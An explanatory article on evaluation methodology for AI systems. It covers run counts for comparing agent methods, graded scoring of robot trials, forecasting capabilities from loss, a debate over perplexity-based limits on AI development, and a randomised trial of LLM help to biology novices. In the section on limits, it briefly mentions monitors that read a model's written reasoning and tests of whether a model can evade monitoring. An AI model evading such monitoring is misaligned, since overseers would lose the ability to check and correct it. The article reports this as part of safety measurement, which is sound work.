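The new estimate was closer to the final-answer rate than expert best-of-N was on nine tasks, and the two tied on the tenth. Its average error was still 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for the milestone estimate, and it was based on only three runs per task. The group considered only complete runs reliable enough for critical decisions.

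### How many runs a comparison needs

A developer who wants to know whether a change helped needs a reliable comparison, but not an accurate completion rate. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), Zeng, Lan and colleagues studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompts, notes or tools. In 171 published results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of that size on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, would take 23 independent runs per method at 80% power. With one run per method, the best of four methods came first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

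Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a gain of this size in coding agents would take far fewer runs. But they compared fixed agents, whereas a rewriting method produces a different agent on each run, which adds a second source of variation.

Zeng and colleagues had language models judge recorded attempts, but this closer look did not solve the problem. The models picked the better of two sets of instructions 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

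Even large gains in pass rates were often misleading. Some benchmarks showed gains of 10 to 40 percentage points, but adding a single instruction usually reproduced most of the gain. This instruction typically told the agent to write its answers in the only format the grader accepted. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

### Comparing robots one trial at a time

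Researchers who test robots on physical tasks often have only 10 to 60 trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining success and intermediate goals in advance and reporting both. Its example report compares two policies, the learned programs that control a robot, on picking up an energy bar and placing it on a tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and Policy B in 14, so the success rates were too close to show which policy was better.

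Policy A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it in six trials. Policy B always picked it up, but failed six times by moving away from the tray or putting the bar somewhere else. A milestone for a secure grasp would favour B by 20 to 14, which is significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.02). But the evaluators found this difference by examining the failures, so the test would be post hoc. B's better grasp also had not led to clearly more completions.

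In another of their examples, two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it. Both policies picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in every trial, but Policy A completed the task in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and Policy C in only 4 of 23 (17%). If the five steps on the rubric, including final success, counted equally, A would score 93% and C 68%. This gap is much smaller than the gap in success rates because both policies completed the first three steps every time.

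Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, measured how many trials graded scores can save. Their procedure, N-SCORE, lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In each round, both policies make one attempt and get a score between 0 and 1. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. The procedure can adjust ξ using the results of earlier rounds, but not the current one. It declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level, and stops without a decision after a maximum number of rounds.

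If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the evidence then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Researchers can therefore check the result after every round without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

Suppose the new policy completes six of eight subtasks in every trial, the old one completes three, and ξ stays at 0.5. Each round multiplies the evidence by about 1.19, so the evidence exceeds 20 after 18 rounds. With pass-or-fail scoring, both policies score 0 every time and the evidence stays at 1. Noise also slows the procedure. If only the new policy passes in one round and only the old one passes in the next, the evidence rises from 1 to 1.5 and then falls to 0.75, although each policy has passed once.

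Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to data from an earlier study, which compared a pretrained and fine-tuned policy with policies trained from scratch for single tasks. The earlier study covered five tasks in simulation, with up to 200 trials per policy, and five on real robots, with up to 50. Before testing, its researchers wrote a rubric for each task with six to eight partial-credit outcomes, giving each subtask equal weight. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies, and undecided tasks count as the maximum number of trials. STEP is a sequential procedure designed for pass-or-fail results.

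| Scoring and procedure | Trials in simulation | Trials on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| Pass or fail, STEP | 1,280 | 376 |
| Pass or fail, N-SCORE | 1,488 | 388 |
| Partial credit, N-SCORE | 598 | 286 |

With N-SCORE, switching from pass-or-fail scoring to partial credit reduced the number of trials needed by 60% in simulation and 26% on hardware. The reductions compared with STEP were 53% and 24%. The reduction compared with a fixed number of trials is larger, but it depends on that number, which was arbitrarily set at 50 for the hardware tasks.

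In simulation, partial credit led to a decision on four tasks with at most a quarter of the trials that STEP needed. Most of the hardware saving came from two tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, where partial credit separated the policies after 29 and 36 trials per policy. Pass-or-fail scoring had not separated them after 50, so it is still unclear whether the policy that made more progress also completes these tasks more often. On the two hardware tasks that both measures could decide, partial credit saved only three and seven trials per policy. One simulated task and one hardware task remained undecided with either measure.

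N-SCORE also accepts continuous scores. It separated four policies in 1,419 trials using the progress scores from RoboArena, a collection of real-world robot trials. An older general-purpose method used 1,881 trials and could not separate two of the policies.

The 5% limit holds only if the trials are independent and conditions stay the same, which is hard to ensure with physical robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw one policy go from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight after people reorganised the lab. The limit also applies only to a score chosen beforehand.

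## Predicting model performance from continuous scores

Developers also use graded scores to predict how well a model will perform before they finish training it. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. The usual score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and better predictions lower the loss. As developers use more compute (the amount of calculation in training), the loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Pass rates often change less regularly, so developers may predict the loss accurately and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

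### The registered GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to register a prediction about pass rates. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of the model's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, using only information available before the training run. The report presents the predictions and results together, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement of when it made the predictions.

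The registered quantity was the mean log pass rate. For each problem, OpenAI estimated the share of a model's attempts that passed, took the logarithm and averaged the logarithms over the problems. It then fitted this formula to the smaller models:

−E[log(pass rate at compute C)] = α · C^(−k),

where E is the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute scores 3 on the left-hand side and that k is 0.2. A thousandfold increase in compute divides the score by about 4, which gives 0.75 for GPT-4. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean over problems) then rises from 5% to 47%.

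The mean log pass rate still counts each attempt as 0 or 1, but the logarithm gives hard problems more influence than they have in a plain average. If a model passes one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 0.5%, doubling the second rate raises the plain average by only 0.25 percentage points, but it raises the mean log pass rate as much as doubling the first would. Rare successes by small models can therefore help predict a larger model's performance.

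The logarithm of zero is undefined, so every model has to solve every problem at least once, however many attempts that takes. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where floor effects were worst, so the registered prediction didn't cover them. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results.

The GPT-4 Technical Report states in its abstract that the smaller models were trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its section on HumanEval says they used "at most 1,000×" less compute, which could also mean that some used more than a thousandth.

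OpenAI plotted the result for the third-easiest group and called the prediction "very accurate". It said the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It did not say how large an error would have counted as a failed prediction, so "very accurate" is a judgement made after seeing the result.

The company also predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not part of the training data. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Some of the models used to fit this curve were trained with 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the prediction was again accurate. Extending earlier results would have given the wrong direction of change on Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning task from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, because GPT-4 reversed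 that trend. OpenAI planned to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance level and larger ones suddenly do much better. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not predict such an ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models.

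Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently, with the same probability. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token, and that the grader accepts only a completely correct answer.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
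| 1 | 2.0 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would do so about half the time. The next three would get about 8, 29 and 54 answers right. The ability would seem to appear at the third model, although accuracy on single tokens had risen with each model. A much larger test would have detected the second model's 0.7% pass rate.

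The calculation also shows why OpenAI used logarithms. The negative logarithm of the last column is five times the loss per token, so it falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. These values follow an exact power law, which a developer could fit to the first three models and use to predict the last two.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models predicted more of the digits correctly in addition problems, so the improvement looked gradual once the researchers gave credit for each digit.

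*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that performance still looks discontinuous on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

The survey also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities. Their score is roughly the total rise across a series of models divided by the median step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is 8.5. This is below their threshold for emergence, although few people would have predicted the 90% from the first three results.

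### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If all-or-nothing scoring were the only cause of the jumps, they should disappear under a continuous score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and evaluated intermediate versions on 12 datasets.

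Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Chance level is 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

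The group then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two continuous measures. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. The second, the Brier score, sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It also improved below the threshold, but it had already been falling before the loss reached that point.

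Du and colleagues warn that a lower Brier score does not always mean a better model. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to one option at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores half that, 0.75, but is no better at identifying the correct answer. A study that pre-registered the Brier score as its progress measure could report this difference as progress.

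Performance improved gradually, rather than in a jump, once the loss fell below 2.2. The flat stretch above 2.2 is a bigger problem for forecasters. Someone who had only models in that range would have seen accuracy stay at 25%, and measuring the probability of the correct option instead would not have revealed the coming improvement. The threshold could be identified only afterwards, and its value depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

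Performance can also jump between models of the same size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained to add numbers, which differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models fell into distinct clusters by how well they generalised to sums of a different length. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and found that the clusters remained.

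This score is still strict, because one badly predicted token determines it, just as one wrong token makes an exact match fail. But it has no pass threshold, so a threshold can't be the whole explanation.

Average pass rates are misleading when models' scores fall into clusters. If 30% of seeds led to a model that solves 90% of problems and the rest to one that solves 5%, the average would be 30.5%, which is far from any model's score. A developer who can afford only one large training run would need to forecast the chance of ending up in each cluster. If the chance of ending up in the higher cluster rose gradually with model size, someone who trained a single model of each size could still see a sudden jump in pass rate.

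*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures during the training of small models, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a model produces rather than its success at a task, so they are weaker evidence about abilities. The paper notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

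### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A continuous score can also be hard to predict if it depends on the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the result of each step in calculating accuracy tracked compute.

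The calculation starts with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this number and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, while converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

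Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the three wrong ones 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%. The correct option has half of the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 4%, but it gives one wrong option 6% and the other two 1% each. The probability of the correct option has quadrupled, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

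Most of the loss of predictability has already happened by the time we calculate the probability of the correct option relative to the others. That score is fully continuous, so the loss begins before anyone applies a pass mark. This may also partly explain why Du and colleagues saw the probability of the correct option stay flat on MMLU at first, since a relative probability can stay flat while the raw probability of the correct answer rises.

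These correlations are for single questions, and averaging over a whole benchmark smooths out some of the irregularity. The mechanism also doesn't apply to HumanEval, where a model writes a program instead of choosing between options.

### Signal, noise and bits-per-byte

Developers often need only a ranking. For example, they may train a small model on each of two text collections to find out which would produce the better large model. *Signal and Noise* examined which benchmarks make such small-scale decisions reliable, using 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models (375 according to the abstract, 465 according to the introduction) with 60 million to 32 billion parameters.

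It measures signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the average score. It measures noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run, also divided by the average. If models average 40% and range from 32% to 47%, the signal is 15/40, or 0.375. If the standard deviation across a model's saved versions is one percentage point, the noise is 1/40, or 0.025. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 15.

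The paper compares the signal-to-noise ratio with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training datasets that small and large models rank in the same order. The main test used 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. Models of up to 750 million parameters were used to predict how models with about a billion parameters would rank them. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79. Neither signal (the spread between models' scores) nor noise (the variation in each model's score) predicted decision accuracy alone, because reliable ranking depends on how large the spread is relative to the variation.

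Replacing the usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) with bits-per-byte raised the ratio on most benchmarks. The table gives the usual score first and bits-per-byte second. The decisions use 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, and the prediction error is for a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct decisions | Prediction error |
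|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74% → 96% | 9.2% → 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55% → 80% | 0.4% → 1.9% |
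| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

The gains were largest on maths and programming tasks that small models can hardly do. With exact-match scoring, the 150-million-parameter models were no better than chance at ranking training texts for GSM8K. The probabilities they gave to the correct solutions contained useful information that exact-match scoring missed.

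Bits-per-byte improved decisions on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced the prediction error on about 73%. Decisions became slightly worse on PIQA and stayed the same on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, and on AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions. The prediction error more than tripled on SQuAD, rose fivefold on Jeopardy, and rose from 0.2% to 4.5% on AutoBencher. The signal-to-noise ratio still went up on SQuAD and Jeopardy, so a score can separate current models more clearly and yet make a larger model's performance harder to predict.

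The paper's formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and the large models. The 95% for MBPP therefore shows that bits-per-byte in small models predicts bits-per-byte in larger ones, but not that it predicts how many programs will run correctly. The prediction errors are percentages of two different quantities, which limits how far they can be compared. A study that registered bits-per-byte as its primary outcome would need separate evidence that this score tracks passes on its task.

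Researchers can also reduce noise by averaging a model's score over its last few saved versions, which raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gained 2.6 percentage points. In a registered study, researchers would have to choose the subjects from earlier data and name them in advance.

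### Perplexity as a basis for limits on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a continuous score to set limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on its internal code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

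GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier values. Du and colleagues found the same difficulty on a small scale. Developers can predict the loss well, but they cannot tell from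 it which abilities to expect.

The proposal acknowledges other weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, small improvements could reflect large gains in ability. Different developers also measure it on different texts.

Models also split text into tokens differently, which changes their loss per token. Suppose two models give a 100-byte passage the same probability, with a total loss of 20 nats. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Bits-per-byte would be 0.29 for both.

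Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text and splitting it the same way, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, as suggesting bits-per-byte for future comparisons between companies.

The published figures soon led to a dispute about the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

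The break alone doesn't show what caused it. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text), and a backlog of ordinary research may then have produced gains all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation by AI. Because a backlog can run out, the cause matters to anyone extrapolating the steeper trend.

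The flat part of the curve is just as hard to interpret. As thezvi pointed out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, above all from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, so a forecaster who looked only at the loss would have missed it.

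This was the main objection in the reply from Anthropic, a rival developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, Kaplan argued, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. They compare loss with Anthropic's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, on which higher is better:

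| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Anthropic's loss figures can't go in the same table as OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

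Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game once it becomes a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, a developer could shift its loss by changing the training setup or test format. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

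The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that the measure misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would rely mainly on those other measurements, including capability benchmarks after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require a trained model, whereas a developer can forecast the loss before the expensive training run begins.

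## A randomized trial of AI assistance that measured both completion and progress

A model's loss and benchmark scores don't measure whether it helps a person finish a difficult task. By early 2025 this question had become pressing in biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get laboratory results.

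Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The trial scored the same people on completion and on progress. Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

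### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants worked on their own in the laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions.

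Firewalls blocked the internet group from using language models. Four of its members later reported using one anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) modeled the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. The last was RNA quantification. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Each task had a success criterion and an easier milestone.

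The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. The statistician and the data analysts were also blind to the groups.

### What the two registrations covered

The team made two entries on AsPredicted, a public registry. It filed the first (number 235922) before participants began any activities. It filed the second (number 249463), which contained the detailed statistical plan, after the trial had started but before the analysts learned who was in which group. Hong and colleagues give no calendar date for either entry.

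| Analysis | Status |
|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Registered, primary |
| Completing each task after the warm-up | Registered, secondary |
| Time until completion | Registered, exploratory |
| Reaching the milestone of each task | Registered as a partial outcome, but not listed as primary, secondary or exploratory |
| Pooled estimate across the tasks | Post hoc |
| Progress through 22 steps, with an ordinal model | Exploratory, and not on the list of registered quantities |

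The second entry also replaced the statistical test named in the first with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had completed the tasks. The original test relied on an approximation that becomes unreliable when successes are few. Both tests were one-sided, so they could show that the AI group did better but not that it did worse.

The team also changed three criteria after the trial began. On day 2, after few participants had passed the warm-up, it added an easier milestone that let participants move on. Anyone who still hadn't reached this milestone by day 10 could move on too. In the cloning task, the team cut the required yield to a fifth of the original before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, while still blind to group assignments, it cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, which had not allowed for the small amounts of material that participants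 received.

The last change affected the primary outcome, which includes virus production. Because the team was blinded, it could not have picked a threshold to favour one group. Lowering the threshold could only add completions, so the counts at the original threshold would have been the same or smaller.

### The completion results

| Outcome | Internet group (76 people) | AI group (77 people) | One-sided P |
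|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 0.290 |

The AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

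The AI group did better on three of the four individual tasks and on the warm-up (82% against 78%). Only cell culture came close to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group completed the cell culture task (P = 0.025). This analysis was registered as supporting evidence, but the team did not correct for testing four tasks.

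The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) and needed a median of three attempts rather than four. Time to completion, also a graded measure, detected a difference here that the completion count narrowly missed. It didn't help with the primary outcome, where the groups differed by only about a tenth of a day.

### Why the primary outcome had so little power

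With five people completing the core tasks in the internet group, the AI group needed at least 13 completions, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. If AI had doubled the rate, so that ten people in the AI group completed the tasks, the difference would still not have been significant.

The team had expected far more completions, planning for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Those rates would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12%, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. A direct calculation for the trial's one-sided Fisher's exact test gives only about 23% power to detect the rise to 12%. Reaching 80% power would have taken more than 300 people per group.

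The planning figures for single tasks show where the estimate went wrong:

| Core task | Planned rate, internet group | Actual rate, internet group | Planned gain from AI | Actual gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 21 points | 6 points |

The plan's forecast of how many people would complete cell culture without AI was nearly correct, but its forecasts for the other two tasks were far off. The forecast benefit from AI was smallest for cell culture, where the trial found the largest benefit. A team using these forecasts to choose one task as its primary outcome would probably have chosen cloning, the only task on which the AI group did worse.

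Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants could swing the result. That explanation is incomplete. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, the single-task rates would imply about one full completion in the internet group and one or two in the AI group, but the actual counts were five and four.

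The people who finished one hard task often finished the others too, partly because participants could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. The primary outcome therefore depended on a handful of unusually capable people, who were assigned to groups at random. Multiplying the AI group's relative success on the three tasks (1.25, 0.85 and 1.54) would suggest that it was 1.6 times as likely to complete the whole sequence, but the observed ratio was 0.79. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem when they multiplied milestone rates for AI agents.

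### What the graded analyses found

With so few completions, Hong and colleagues turned to analyses that use more of the data, first pooling all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model includes each participant's skill level and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few completions. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the chance of success by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

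For the core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well above the observed ratio of 0.79 for completing all three, because the model also uses the better results from single tasks. The estimate deserves more weight if help with cell culture is informative about help with cloning. Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for single tasks.

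The upper limit of 2.62 is one of the trial's more useful results, because it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. It matches the upper limit for the primary outcome only by coincidence.

The second analysis divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The first step in each task was to start it. In three of the tasks, participants then had to request materials and request the correct ones, and the later steps were intermediate results and full success. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

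A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence of a real advantage than it would be if the steps were independent. With independent steps, a group with no real advantage would lead at 21 or more about once in 180,000 trials. But within a task, a group that leads at the start tends to stay ahead to the end. The same 153 people also attempted all four tasks, so a group that happened to contain more persistent people would be ahead on most of the tasks.

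The ordinal model avoids counting the same lead several times. It uses the furthest step each person reached in a task to estimate a single odds ratio, which applies to reaching each step. With an odds ratio of 1.5, if half of the internet group reaches step 3, the model predicts that 60% of the AI group will. If a tenth of the internet group finishes, it predicts that about 14% of the AI group will. Hong and colleagues fitted the model to each task separately. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the count of 21 out of 22 appears to be.

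The model also assumes the odds ratio is the same at every step. In cloning, the AI group led at the first six steps and trailed at the seventh, which counts as success. A single odds ratio averages over this reversal, so a high probability that AI helped people get further in cloning doesn't mean AI made them more likely to finish.

Some of the AI group's early lead may have come from starting faster. In the cloning task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Participants also reported the first step of every task themselves, and they knew whether they had AI. The blinded assessors judged only the samples submitted later.

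### Milestones set before anyone knew the success rates

The registered milestones were supposed to capture partial progress. Hong and colleagues write that they came relatively late in the tasks, which limited how well they could separate people who had made substantial early progress from people who had made little or none. The counts bear this out:

| Task | Internet group: reached milestone / completed | AI group: reached milestone / completed | One-sided P for the milestone |
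|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 / 42 | 58 / 53 | 0.099 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 / 14 | 22 / 12 | 0.307 |
| Virus production | 10 / 9 | 10 / 14 | 0.607 |
| RNA quantification | 7 / 5 | 14 / 8 | 0.084 |

In the cell culture task, 107 people reached the milestone and 95 of them completed the task, so the milestone added information about only the 12 who didn't finish. In the other three tasks, more than 70% of each group never reached the milestone. Someone who spent weeks on cloning and just missed the milestone got the same score as someone who never started.

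Fourteen people in the AI group completed the virus production task, but only ten reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without passing the supposed halfway point. The milestone and the success criterion used different measurements, and the team lowered the success threshold after the trial. The paper mentions no such change to the milestone, which may have left it harder to meet than the success criterion for some people. When the researchers later defined their steps, they used a cut-off of 5% on the milestone's measurement instead of the registered 25%.

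The milestones ended up too late, probably because the team expected 58.5% of the internet group to complete cloning. At that rate, most people would have reached a milestone shortly before the end, and one near the beginning would have shown little because nearly everyone would have passed it. The actual completion rate was 18%, so the most informative point was much earlier in the task.

A badly placed milestone can more than double the number of people a trial needs. To detect a doubling of the odds of reaching the milestone with 80% power in a one-sided test, researchers need about 105 people per group if half of the control group reaches it, and about 220 if only a tenth does. This trial would therefore have had somewhat too few people even with the best possible milestone, one that half of the control group reached.

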